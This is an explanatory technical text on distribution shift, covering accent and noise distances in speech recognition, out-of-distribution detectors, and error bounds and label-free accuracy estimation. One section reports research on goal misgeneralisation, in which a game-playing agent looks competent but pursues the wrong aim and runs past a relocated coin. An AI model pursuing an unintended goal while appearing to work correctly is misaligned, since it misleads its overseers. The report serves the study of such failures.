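A café chain that measures how far each customer's speech is from its reference recordings can get the same large distance from an acoustic shift or a semantic shift. An acoustic shift is a change in how speech sounds while the words stay the same, as when a customer orders a flat white in an accent that none of the recordings contain. A semantic shift is a change in what the speech is about or means, as when a customer who sounds like the people in the recordings asks whether the brownies contain nuts, but every recording was a coffee order. Adapting to the speaker's voice might help the ordering system with the flat white, but it won't help with the question about nuts if the system has no category for allergies.

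### Noise, echo and bandwidth

Acoustic shift is easier to measure than semantic shift because much of it comes down to physical quantities. The most common is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which Huo and colleagues used to grade the noise in their test of Whisper:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise) decibels

If the speech has four times the power of the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 6 dB. When a speaker in the open air doubles their distance from the microphone, the speech reaches it with a quarter of the power, so the SNR drops by 6 dB, in this case to 0. Decibels mean the same thing everywhere, and calculating the SNR doesn't require a recogniser's training data.

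Reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, or to a millionth of its power, after the source stops. It is around half a second in a furnished living room but can be several seconds in a large church, where each syllable overlaps with the ones after it. Bandwidth is the range of frequencies in a recording. Traditional telephone lines carried roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, which cut off much of the energy that distinguishes "s" from "f" and is why people on the phone say "S for sugar".

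An engineer who mixes noise into clean speech knows the power of each exactly, but a deployed recogniser receives only the mixture and has to estimate them, for example by measuring the noise in the pauses between words. This works well for fan noise but badly in a café, where much of the noise is other people talking.

Comparing recordings of the same words can isolate a change in sound. The VOiCES collection consists of audiobook readings re-recorded in real rooms with various microphones and background noises. Berkowitz, in *Distribution Shift and Audio Data*, used it to test whether an automatic check could detect a change in background noise. He used a neural network to turn each clip into a list of numbers, then ran a two-sample test comparing 50 clips without added noise to 50 clips with it. Some of the p-values were too small to show on his chart. Because all the conditions used the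 same readings, neither the words nor the speakers could explain the difference. Even so, he suggests that classical estimates of the signal-to-noise ratio may do much better than such general tests when the problem is degraded audio.

### Measuring accents

Linguists have traditionally used phonetic edit distance to measure how much accents differ, since accents have no unit like the decibel. Someone transcribes two speakers' pronunciations in phonetic symbols, and an algorithm counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one transcription into the other. For example, a Dutch speaker who says "sick" for "thick" makes one substitution. A refined version gives less weight to substitutions between sounds that often correspond between speakers, so swapping two similar vowels adds less to the distance than swapping a vowel and a consonant.

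Transcribing is slow, and a fixed set of symbols misses fine differences. The alternative is to compare the audio directly. This method cuts two recordings of the same word into short frames, describes each frame with a list of numbers, and aligns the frames using dynamic time warping. This algorithm finds the alignment with the smallest total distance between matched frames, and lets one frame match several in case one speaker is slower. The numbers can be mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise a frame's mix of low and high frequencies, or embeddings, which are the internal activations of a neural network trained on speech.

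*Neural Representations for Modeling Variation in Speech* (Bartelds, de Vries and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods with human judgement. The main dataset contained recordings of 280 non-native speakers of English, with 99 different native languages, all reading the same 69-word paragraph. More than a thousand Americans had rated how native the speakers sounded. The researchers calculated each speaker's average distance from 115 native speakers and checked how closely it followed the ratings. They did the same for 62 Dutch speakers of English, and for 15 Norwegian dialects that Norwegian pupils had compared with their own.

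| Correlation with listeners' ratings (1 is perfect, signs removed) | English, many native languages | English, Dutch speakers | Norwegian dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from wav2vec 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Phonetic edit distance | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| MFCCs | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The embeddings came from a version of wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden fragments of it, that had been further trained to transcribe English. On the main collection, they accounted for 76% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the other two distances raised this only to 77%, so the phonetic transcriptions were nearly redundant. On Norwegian, edit distance matched the ratings clearly better than the embeddings did. The network was trained on English audiobooks, so its embeddings may lack features for differences that matter in Norwegian.

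They also tested the effect of changing only the microphone. They recorded the word "living" ten times on a laptop and ten times on a phone, and scaled all distances to lie between 0 and 1. With MFCCs, ordinary repetitions on the same device were 0.23 apart, and switching devices raised the distance to 0.88. Lengthening the word's first syllable, which is a real difference in pronunciation, raised it only to 0.80. With wav2vec 2.0, switching devices raised the distance only from 0.18 to 0.29, while the longer syllable raised it to 0.91. A system that used MFCCs could therefore mistake a new phone for a new accent.

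All these comparisons need two people to say the same words, which customers rarely do. McGhee, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Flexible and Interpretable Accent Distance Measurements*, get around this with optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one speaker's collection of sounds into another's. Suppose one speaker's sounds lie at 1 and 5 on some scale, and another's at 2 and 9. Pairing 1 with 2 and 5 with 9 takes moves of 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. The other pairing takes moves of 8 and 3, an average of 5.5. The distance between the speakers is the smaller figure, 2.5. In general, if Cᵢⱼ is the distance between sound i of one speaker and sound j of the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the total that moves from i to j, then

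distance = min over P of Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ

McGhee and colleagues use 1,000 points per speaker. Each point is a typical position of the tongue, lips and jaw, plus two numbers for voicing and nasality. A neural network estimates all of these from the audio.

The researchers tested the distance on Scottish, English and Irish speakers by assigning each speaker to the group with the smallest average distance. This was right 94% of the time, compared with 99% when the speakers read the same sentences and the recordings could be aligned. A simpler distance based on the resonances of vowels was right 74% of the time. The tongue positions also make the result easier to interpret. For a speaker from Dublin and one from Stockton-on-Tees, the aligned recordings differed most at the "r" in "airport" and "store", which only the Dubliner pronounced. But accuracy peaked at seven and a half minutes of speech per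 speaker, which is more than a short interaction, such as ordering coffee, would provide. Sorting people into three groups also doesn't show that the distance grows with the strength of an accent.

The strong results for whole speakers don't carry over to individual syllables. Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, made artificial copies of two Scottish and two Australian voices and asked 47 listeners from the same regions to mark the parts of words where the accent differed from the original. They calculated seven distances for each part, including speaker embeddings, accent embeddings and pitch. None of these distances correlated above 0.22 with the share of listeners who marked the part.

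Part of the problem is that the listeners agreed little with one another, scoring only about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also struggled to separate accent from voice. Their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.57 even for a system that mostly kept the accent and distorted the voice. Bartelds and colleagues had an easier target because they averaged over dozens of words and a mean of 157 ratings per speaker, and their speakers ranged from near-native to very foreign.

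The sizes of embedding distances also aren't comparable across models, which is why *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech and their voice clones* (2026) analyses each model separately. A distance of 0.4 may be large for one model and small for another, so an engineer who replaces the embedding model has to set every threshold again.

### Detecting an unfamiliar dialect

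A yes-or-no version of the problem is to detect whether a speaker's dialect was absent from training. Das, Vadi and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Dialect Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained wav2vec 2.0 to distinguish Southern, Northern, Welsh and Scottish English. They calculated each new recording's Mahalanobis distance from the training data at all 12 layers of the network, then checked whether the 12 distances together were unusual compared with those of the training recordings. The method detected unfamiliar dialects (Indian, American, Nigerian and Australian English) with an AUROC of 96%, compared with 78% for an ordinary Mahalanobis detector and 64% for maximum softmax probability.

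The same method reached only 80% on Spanish. The network had trained on Argentinian, Peruvian, Colombian and Chilean speakers, and the unfamiliar dialects were Venezuelan and Puerto Rican. The score may be lower because these dialects are more alike than the English ones. But all the Spanish recordings came from one collection, while the unfamiliar English dialects came from different collections than the familiar ones. Different collections usually mean different rooms and microphones, so the English detector may have been partly detecting those differences. The Spanish result is therefore a safer guide to how well the method detects dialects.

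### Why meaning has no comparable scale

A silent room is a fixed reference point for noise, and a chosen group of speakers can be one for accent. The zero point for semantic shift is much less clear, because almost every new sentence differs in meaning from every training sentence. Image researchers avoid this problem by counting only new categories. An image has undergone semantic shift if its correct label isn't among the training labels, and otherwise it hasn't, however odd the image is. This definition is clear, but it doesn't measure how large a shift is.

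Even this definition depends on the task. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. If the classifier has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, a cat is a familiar category with a new appearance, even though it seems to be a new category. Similarly, the question about nuts involves hardly any shift for a system that only transcribes, because "nuts" is an ordinary word. For a system that has to turn speech into coffee orders, the question falls outside everything it can do.

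Small changes in form can also reverse a meaning. Replacing "off" with "on" in the command "turn the oven off at nine" changes one word in six, a distance of 17% by the word error rate formula, but reverses the instruction. "Switch the cooker off at nine" changes two words, a distance of 33%, but keeps the original meaning. Sentence embeddings can capture such differences better than word counts, but the distance then depends on which differences the embedding model learned to represent.

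### One command in four situations

Suppose a company trains a voice assistant to control lamps, using recordings of Americans in quiet rooms. A clinic buys it and connects it to its lamps and a fridge full of vaccines. Someone says "turn it off". The sound can be familiar or unfamiliar, and so can the meaning, because "it" may be a lamp or the fridge. Suppose the assistant also calculates a Mahalanobis distance from the audio.

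| | "It" is a lamp | "It" is the vaccine fridge |
|---|---|---|
| American speaker, quiet room | Low score. The lamp goes off, as it should. | Low score. The vaccines spoil. |
| Glaswegian speaker, noisy fan | High score. The transcript may still be right. | High score. Caution is appropriate, but only because of the fan and the accent. |

Each row contains the same audio twice, so any score calculated from the audio alone must be the same in both columns. If the assistant asks for confirmation whenever the score is high, it will needlessly ask the Glaswegian to confirm commands about lamps, but carry out the American's command about the fridge without confirmation.

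More sensitive features wouldn't help here, because the difference isn't in the recording. The assistant needs information about what is plugged in. A command such as "turn the fridge off" is easier to detect because it contains a word that was missing from training. A detector that works on the transcript might flag that word, but it would need a correct transcript, so heavy noise could hide the semantic shift.

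### Detectors that react to appearance

Image research shows how often this confusion happens in practice. To test it, one needs new categories whose photographs otherwise resemble the training photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built such a set for networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 standard categories. They took new categories from the larger ImageNet collection, whose makers had gathered all the images in the same way. They then removed every category that overlapped with a familiar one, and spent 26 hours checking the rest by eye. This left 31,807 images in 637 categories. (They left out all living things because the labels were too inconsistent, so the set says little about a new animal among familiar ones.)

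In tests of nine detectors on 13 networks, none beat maximum softmax probability by even one AUROC point on the new set. On an older test set from a different source, the best detector had beaten it by 5.5 points. Much of the apparent progress on the older set may therefore have come from differences in how the pictures were collected.

A harder test mixed the two kinds of shift by pairing photographs of new categories with sketches of familiar ones. A detector of new categories should rate the photograph as more unusual. Maximum softmax probability did so 46% of the time, Mahalanobis distance 31% and k-nearest-neighbour distance 26%. The two feature-based distances did far worse than chance because they mostly responded to the drawing style.

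Even zooming in on a photograph can change how familiar a detector rates it. ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, initially scored one picture of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the new-category images. After the zoom, the picture scored as more familiar than only 62% of them, although the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. Detectors should perform at chance on a network with random weights, because it has had no training data and so no image can be more familiar to it than another. When tested on such networks, the detectors instead rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

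Whether this is a fault depends on what the detector is for. Networks misclassify many sketches, so an alarm may be useful to someone who wants to catch errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore repeated the tests using misclassified images as the target. Maximum softmax probability beat every other detector in all five comparisons. With sketches as the familiar categories, it reached 77%, compared with 51% for Mahalanobis distance.

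Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argued in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a good detector should accept familiar categories in unfamiliar styles. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used printed letters as the unfamiliar category. When the familiar test images were also from MNIST, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 88.8%. The AUROC fell to 32.5% when they added other digits to the familiar images, some from street photographs of house numbers and some scanned from envelopes. The letters have plain backgrounds much like those of the MNIST digits, while the house numbers are colour photographs with walls in the background.

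Even a score built only on style passed the older test almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.8%. It used the average and spread of each feature in the network's first layer, which reflect things like contrast and texture and hardly depend on which digit is in the picture. The test therefore can't show whether a detector recognises new meanings.

Their remedy was to subtract the style. They assume that an image's features split into a semantic part xₛ and a stylistic part xₙ, and that these are independent, so that p(x) = p(xₛ) p(xₙ). It follows that

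log p(xₛ) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

They estimated p(x) from the network's last features and p(xₙ) from the first-layer statistics. An image with an unusual style has low values for both, so the effect of style roughly cancels out. On the test with the added house numbers and envelopes, this raised the AUROC for letters to 96.7%. The gain was much smaller for more complex images. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the new score averaged 75.7% on similar-looking new categories, compared with 72.5% for Mahalanobis distance.

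The assumption of independence is also doubtful for speech. Glaswegians and Texans differ in how they pronounce words and in which places, football teams and food they talk about, so accent and topic tend to shift together. A score that subtracts everything accent can predict may also subtract some of the change in topic.

### Grading both kinds of shift

Long's benchmark grades images both by how far their meaning has moved from the training categories and by their appearance. The paper's subtitle refers to the sorites paradox, in which a heap of sand loses one grain at a time and there is no obvious point at which it stops being a heap. Long thinks it is a similar mistake to ask whether an image is out of distribution, and that one should instead measure how far it has shifted.

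The measurement relies on CLIP, a model that gives images and captions comparable features, so a photograph of a dog has features close to those of the caption "a photo of a dog". A caption is easy to edit so that only the object changes ("a photo of a cat") or only the style changes ("a sketch of a dog"). Using such captions, Long trained a rotation of CLIP's features. After the rotation, the first half of the features should change mainly with the object, and the second half mainly with the style. Because images and captions have comparable features, the same rotation can also separate object from style in images.

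The degree of each shift is the distance to the nearest training image in the relevant half:

D_sem(x) = min over training images t of dist(x_sem, t_sem)

D_cov(x) = min over training images t of dist(x_cov, t_cov)

Here dist is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. Long divided each of the two scales into eight levels, giving 64 groups of images. The groups range from subspecies of familiar animals to objects such as gaskets, and from clear colour photographs to blurry black-and-white ones.

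For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest. Changes in appearance had much less effect. For maximum softmax probability, each extra semantic level raised AUROC by 5.6 points on average, while each extra appearance level lowered it by about 2. This seems to contradict the finding that detectors respond more to appearance than to meaning.

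The difference in test images explains at least some of it. Long's main set is mostly ordinary photographs, so even its highest level of appearance shift is fairly mild. When Long generated images in stronger styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors did start to rate images as less familiar because of their style. Sketches are closer to the paper cut-outs than to the photographs.

The semantic and appearance scales also have no common unit, so a step on one is not the same amount of change as a step on the other, and wider steps would make a detector look more sensitive. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried to solve this by comparing restyled familiar images with images of new categories at equal distances from the training images. They still found that several detectors responded more strongly to the restyled images. But they measured those distances with another neural network, so "equal"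 depends on that network's features, just as Long's degrees depend on CLIP. Images can be ranked by degree on either scale, but it isn't clear from the evidence which kind of shift affects detectors more in general.

### Background and meaning in text

Text has a similar division. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes background shift from semantic shift. Background shift occurs, for example, when a classifier trained to judge whether film reviews are positive is given restaurant reviews. Semantic shift occurs, for example, when a news article is about a topic that was absent from training. The paper compares two ways to detect these shifts: a classifier's maximum softmax probability and the likelihood that a language model assigns to the text. Likelihood was better at detecting background shift, and softmax probability was better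 at detecting semantic shift.

This makes sense because a language model predicts every word and so responds to vocabulary and style, while a classifier learns mainly what separates its categories. An engineer could compute both scores to get some idea of which kind of shift has occurred. But both scores generally failed on test sets designed to expose classifiers' mistakes, so two low scores don't show that an input is safe.

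### Tracing speech recognition errors to sound or text

Speech recognisers use the surrounding words as well as the sound. If a bus drowns out the last word of "I'd like a cup of", a recogniser can still guess "tea" or "coffee". Unusual wording removes this help, so errors on a new group of speakers might come from their pronunciation or from their choice of words. Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024), in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, developed a way to tell these causes apart.

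They borrowed it from a 1988 experiment on human hearing, in which people listened through noise to random words, grammatical nonsense and sensible sentences. If eᵢ is the error rate on unpredictable text and e꜀ is the error rate on more predictable text at the same noise level, the two were related by

e꜀ = eᵢᵏ

The exponent k measures how much predictability helps listeners. If k = 1, predictability doesn't help. For sensible sentences, k was about 2.72, so listeners who missed half of the random words would miss about 15% (0.5^2.72) of the words in sensible sentences.

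To test the recognisers, the researchers sorted sentences into three bands of predictability, using a language model trained on text similar to the recognisers' training text. They then added white noise at many levels and found the k that fitted best. On clean audiobooks, a large version of wav2vec 2.0 had a k of 1.57 between the least and most predictable bands, so by the formula, a 50% error rate on the least predictable sentences would correspond to about 34% on the most predictable ones. An older recogniser with a simpler language model had a k of 1.34.

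They applied the method to interviews with African American speakers from Rochester, New York, and Princeville, North Carolina. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether recognisers do badly on African American English because of its grammar and vocabulary or because of its pronunciation. The table shows word error rates for the large wav2vec 2.0 model without added noise.

| Predictability of the text | Audiobooks, WER % | Rochester, WER % | Princeville, WER % |
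|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.5 | 14.6 | 37.8 |
| Medium | 2.2 | 20.8 | 47.0 |
| Low | 4.4 | 26.0 | 54.3 |

The interviews do contain less predictable text. Only 18% of the Rochester sentences were in the high band, compared with 37% of the audiobook sentences. But if the Rochester recordings had the audiobooks' mix of the three bands, their average error rate would fall only from about 21% to 19%, still far above the audiobooks' 2.2%. Princeville's would fall from about 46% to 44%. By this rough calculation, text that is harder for the language model to predict accounts for about two percentage points of the error rate in each town.

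The researchers base their argument on k. If the recognisers had been bad at predicting these speakers' words, predictable sentences should have helped less and k should have fallen towards 1. Instead, the average k across five recognisers rose from 1.40 on the audiobooks to 1.53 in Rochester and 1.67 in Princeville. The researchers conclude that most of the errors come from how the recognisers handle sound. They admit that the higher values are probably inflated, because k tends to be larger when error rates are high, and these recordings rarely had error rates below 50% once the researchers had added noise. At similar error rates, however, k was still usually at least as high as on the audiobooks.

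The evidence for an acoustic cause is strong, but dialect may not be the only acoustic difference. One group was reading audiobooks and the other was talking in interviews, so recording quality and casual speech could account for part of the gap. Comparing the interviewees with white speakers from the same towns, interviewed and recorded in the same way, would help separate these causes from dialect.

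### Familiar inputs and the wrong aim

An agent, an AI system that takes actions instead of only labelling inputs, can fail badly even when its inputs look almost the same as in training. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong aim. Langosco and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

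During training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor learning either aim over the other. The new levels had the same kinds of walls, monsters and coins as the old ones and differed only in the coin's position, so a distance calculated from the images would probably be small. Someone watching the agent would also see it jump competently and notice nothing wrong until it passed the coin.

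A system that adapts in proportion to distance would therefore respond only slightly to a change that makes the agent's whole plan wrong. Developers could give the coin's position more weight in the distance measure only if they knew that it mattered, and then they could vary the position during training instead.

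## Predicting errors from the size of a shift

A large shift can do little harm. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one week of the simulation, a failed lookup wiped out the profile data of a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have improved the predictions very little. A small shift can also cause a serious error. If a customer orders fifteen coffees through a café's speech recognition system and drops the final "n" of "fifteen", the recording differs from a standard one by only a fraction of a second, but the café may make fifty.

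The distance between an input and the training data doesn't show whether a shift has moved the input across the boundary between two answers. To estimate an error rate from distances, an engineer also needs an assumption about the right answers in deployment.

### The Ben-David bound

The best-known link between distance and error comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam. Write ε₀(h) for the error rate of a classifier h on the training distribution and ε\*(h) for its error rate in deployment. The classifier belongs to a class of allowed classifiers, for example all those with straight boundaries. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

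ε\*(h) ≤ ε₀(h) + ½ d + 4 √[ (2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ] + λ

The training error ε₀(h) is easy to measure, because the engineer has labels for the training distribution.

The divergence d measures the distance between the training inputs and the deployment inputs. Any two classifiers from the class disagree on some fraction of each set, and d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs of classifiers. Calculating d doesn't require labels.

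The square-root term allows for sampling error. Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs in each set, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can split into two groups in every possible way. For a simple class with v = 10, 10,000 inputs per set and δ = 5%, this term alone is 0.57. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about two million inputs per set.

The joint error λ is the lowest total of training error and deployment error that any single classifier in the class could achieve.

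To prove the bound, let g be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong in deployment, either g is wrong too or h and g disagree, so ε\*(h) is at most ε\*(g) plus their rate of disagreement in deployment. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in training by at most ½ d, and the rate in training is at most ε₀(h) + ε₀(g). Adding these up gives ε₀(h) + ½ d + λ, and the square-root term accounts for estimating d from samples.

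In practice the bound is often useless. If an allowed classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, for example by detecting the hum of a new microphone, then d is generally 2 and the bound is at least 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, say such bounds are usually vacuous in real settings.

A deeper problem is that λ includes an error rate in deployment, so it depends on labels that the engineer doesn't have. Suppose a classifier trained on transcripts without any "um" has to decide whether to print each one for the law firm that wants them all. The audio is the same in training and deployment, so the true divergence is 0, but a classifier that never prints an "um" has no training error and a deployment error of 100%. Every classifier's two error rates add up to 1 here, so λ = 1. For a customer who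 doesn't want any "um" printed, λ = 0, even though the unlabelled audio could be identical to the law firm's.

### Why no method works for every shift

The problem remains even if such changes of instruction are ruled out. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without restrictions on the classifier, estimating its accuracy in deployment is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. The accuracy can then be known only if the training distribution, the deployment inputs and any assumptions made together determine how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

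They illustrate this with two bell curves, but a simpler example works too. Suppose a recogniser distinguishes "pen" from "pin" by whether the vowel sounds like an "e" or an "i". In training the two words are equally common, and 90% of the pens and 30% of the pins have the "e" sound. The recogniser outputs "pen" for every "e" and "pin" for every "i", so it gets 20% of the training words wrong. In deployment, the share of "e" sounds rises from 60% to 84%.

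If this is a covariate shift, a quarter of the "e" sounds are still pins and an eighth of the "i" sounds are still pens. The error rate rises to 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 23%. If it is a label shift, 90% of the words must now be "pen", and the error rate falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 12%. The sounds have the same frequencies in both cases, so any method that gives the right estimate for one gives the wrong estimate for the other.

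Assuming covariate shift isn't enough to guarantee successful learning either. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that one also needs similar inputs and a classifier that does well on both distributions. They also found pairs of tasks that can't be told apart without deployment labels, where importance weighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from deployment, though, which are often cheap to collect.

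### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Practical methods therefore rely on assumptions that hold for many shifts but not all. Suppose a speech recogniser for one-word commands got eight of ten labelled recordings from a quiet room right, and an engineer also has ten unlabelled recordings from a café.

| | Confidence in each of the ten answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.88 |
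| Café | 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78, 0.75, 0.70, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.79 |

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the recogniser's average confidence, which is 79% in the café. This estimate assumes that the recogniser is calibrated there, although the recogniser was already overconfident by eight points in the quiet room. The estimate's error is at most the expected calibration error (ECE), and equals it when the model is overconfident at every confidence level. Jia and Van hamme's audiobook-trained recogniser had an ECE of 24 points on the volunteers' recordings, so its average confidence could have misjudged the share of correct output words by up to that much.

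Difference of confidences corrects for the recogniser's overconfidence in the quiet room. Average confidence fell by nine points between the quiet room and the café, so the method subtracts nine points from the measured accuracy of 80% and predicts 71%. This assumes the recogniser is equally overconfident in both places. Whisper's overconfidence grew sharply in very heavy noise, so the assumption can fail badly under a large shift. Another version uses several labelled shifts to learn how much accuracy drops for a given fall in confidence. Garg and colleagues object that this relation varies with the kind of shift, and that the engineer may not have labelled examples of the right kind.

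Average thresholded confidence, Garg and colleagues' own method, has three steps:

1. Find a threshold such that the share of quiet recordings below it equals the error rate there. Two of the ten answers were wrong, so the threshold must lie between 0.70 and 0.85, say at 0.80.
2. Count the café recordings below the threshold. There are five.
3. Report that share as the error rate, which gives an estimated accuracy of 50%.

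The number of quiet recordings below 0.80 has to match the number that the recogniser got wrong, which is two, but they don't have to be the same recordings. The method assumes that the number of café recordings below 0.80 also matches the number of errors there, which nobody can check without labels. Garg and colleagues tested it on image and text datasets with corrupted images, new subpopulations and natural changes, and report that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It fails when the shift produces confident mistakes. If noise pushed every café recording above 0.80, the method would predict perfect accuracy even if many of the transcripts were wrong.

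### Agreement between models

One can train a second network on the same data from a different random start, and measure how often the two networks agree on the deployment inputs, instead of using confidence. Suppose 80% of all such networks would output "stop" for a recording and 20% would output "top". Two randomly chosen networks agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the votes are calibrated, "stop" is the right answer for 80% of recordings with this split and "top" for 20%. A random network is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.68. The agreement rate therefore equals the accuracy, and one can measure it without labels.

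Predicting accuracy from how often two networks agree again requires calibration in deployment, which Garg and colleagues say networks rarely have on unfamiliar data. For example, two networks trained on American speech may both transcribe a New Zealander's "pen" as "pin", so they agree on the wrong word. A variant trains many networks and assumes that the same straight line relates agreement on familiar data to agreement in deployment, and accuracy on familiar data to accuracy in deployment. The engineer can then fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy.

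Rosenfeld and Garg compared their own method with three earlier estimators on a wide range of image datasets. The earlier estimators were good on average but did not show which individual estimates to trust. They usually overestimated accuracy, and by more as true accuracy fell. This is the worst pattern for a system that adapts in proportion to the shift, because the system will adapt too little when the shift is largest.

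### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg's alternative is to look for a pessimistic but plausible set of right answers. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on training inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment inputs. The disagreement discrepancy between a classifier h and a critic g is

Δ(h, g) = ε\*(h, g) − ε₀(h, g)

where ε(h, g) is the share of inputs on which they give different answers. If y stands for the true labels, then ε\*(h) = ε₀(h) + Δ(h, y) by definition. The engineer can't calculate Δ(h, y), but can replace it with the critic's discrepancy. This gives an upper bound on the error as long as the true labels don't produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does. With n₀ training and n\* deployment inputs, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

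ε\*(h) ≤ ε₀(h) + Δ(h, g) + √[ (n₀ + 4n\*) log(1/δ) / (2n₀n\*) ]

The error and discrepancy on the right are measured on the samples. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate in training, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of the training inputs and 31% of the deployment inputs. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, the bound is 5 + 27 + 3.4 = 35.4%. With 1,000 of each, the last term grows to 10.7 points and the bound to 42.7%.

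This bound is much tighter than Ben-David and colleagues' because the critic has to disagree with the one classifier the engineer cares about. A microphone hum can perfectly separate the two sets of recordings, but it leads to a large discrepancy only if a simple critic can use it to disagree with the classifier.

Rosenfeld and Garg used linear critics, which take the network's features or logits as inputs. They report that the bound held "effectively 100% of the time", even when accuracy had dropped by 70 points. The few exceptions all involved one type of learned features, for which they had expected problems. A safe bound will often overstate the error, so they also offer less cautious versions for users who can tolerate more risk.

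The bound fails for the law firm. Its audio matches the training audio, so no critic can disagree more often in deployment than in training, and the bound stays near 0 while the true error rate is 100%. A weak critic also makes the bound too low, so the bound depends on how well the critic is trained as well as on the assumption about the true labels. Training uses a smooth substitute for the number of disagreements, because the number itself doesn't change smoothly with the critic's parameters. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) analyses substitutes that may not lead to the strongest critic even with unlimited data.

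### Estimating word error rate without a transcript

Speech researchers had started on the same problem earlier. In 2012, Variani and Hermansky's *Estimating Classifier Performance in Unknown Noise* measured how far a recogniser's output had moved from its usual pattern. For every short frame of audio, their network gave the probability of each of 40 phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. One phoneme usually stands out in clean speech, but noise spreads the probability over several phonemes and changes which ones are likely together.

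They took the logarithms of these probabilities and calculated their average and their matrix of average products, first for all the clean training speech and then for a few seconds of test speech. The distance between the two is

d = √[ (μ_test − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_test − μ) ] + log(|Σ| / |Σ_test|)

The first part is a Mahalanobis distance between the averages μ. The second compares the determinants of the matrices Σ, which reflect how the phonemes vary together.

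The test data consisted of clean speech and four kinds of noise, each at seven levels from 30 dB to 0 dB. The distance correlated strongly with the phoneme error rate, and using more than about four seconds of speech did little to strengthen the correlation. This distance can predict errors better than a distance based on raw audio because it ignores changes in sound that don't affect the phoneme probabilities. But the experiment varied only noise, and the recogniser output phonemes instead of words.

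Hermansky, Burget and colleagues took this further at a 2014 workshop in Prague (*Towards Machines That Know When They Do Not Know*). They split the sound into five frequency bands and built 31 recognisers, one for each combination of bands. For each of 400 sentences, they tried to predict which recogniser would be most accurate, both in clean speech and in nine kinds of noise.

The best predictor used the timing of speech. A phoneme lasts for a fraction of a second, so the recogniser's phoneme probabilities should be similar in frames from the same sound and different in frames from different sounds. The delta-M measure is the difference between the dissimilarity across sounds and the dissimilarity within a sound. It correlated with accuracy better than the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how uncertain the recogniser is. The advantage was largest for steady noise in a narrow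 band, which can make a recogniser highly confident and entirely wrong. A steady hum might keep one phoneme's probability near 1 for several seconds, which gives a low entropy and wrongly suggests few errors, but real speech doesn't hold one phoneme that long.

Choosing a recogniser by any of these predictors gave fewer errors than always using all five bands. But picking the best of 31 recognisers only requires ranking them. To report that one word in four is wrong, a system also has to convert the predictor's score into an error rate.

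Current estimators typically learn this conversion. Engineers run a recogniser on transcribed speech, calculate the word error rate (WER) of each recording, and train a network to predict it from the audio and the recogniser's output. A simpler method adds up the word confidences, but it can't count missing words. In the earlier heating example, perfect confidences would reveal the wrong word and the added word but not the dropped "the", so the estimated WER would be 20% instead of 30%.

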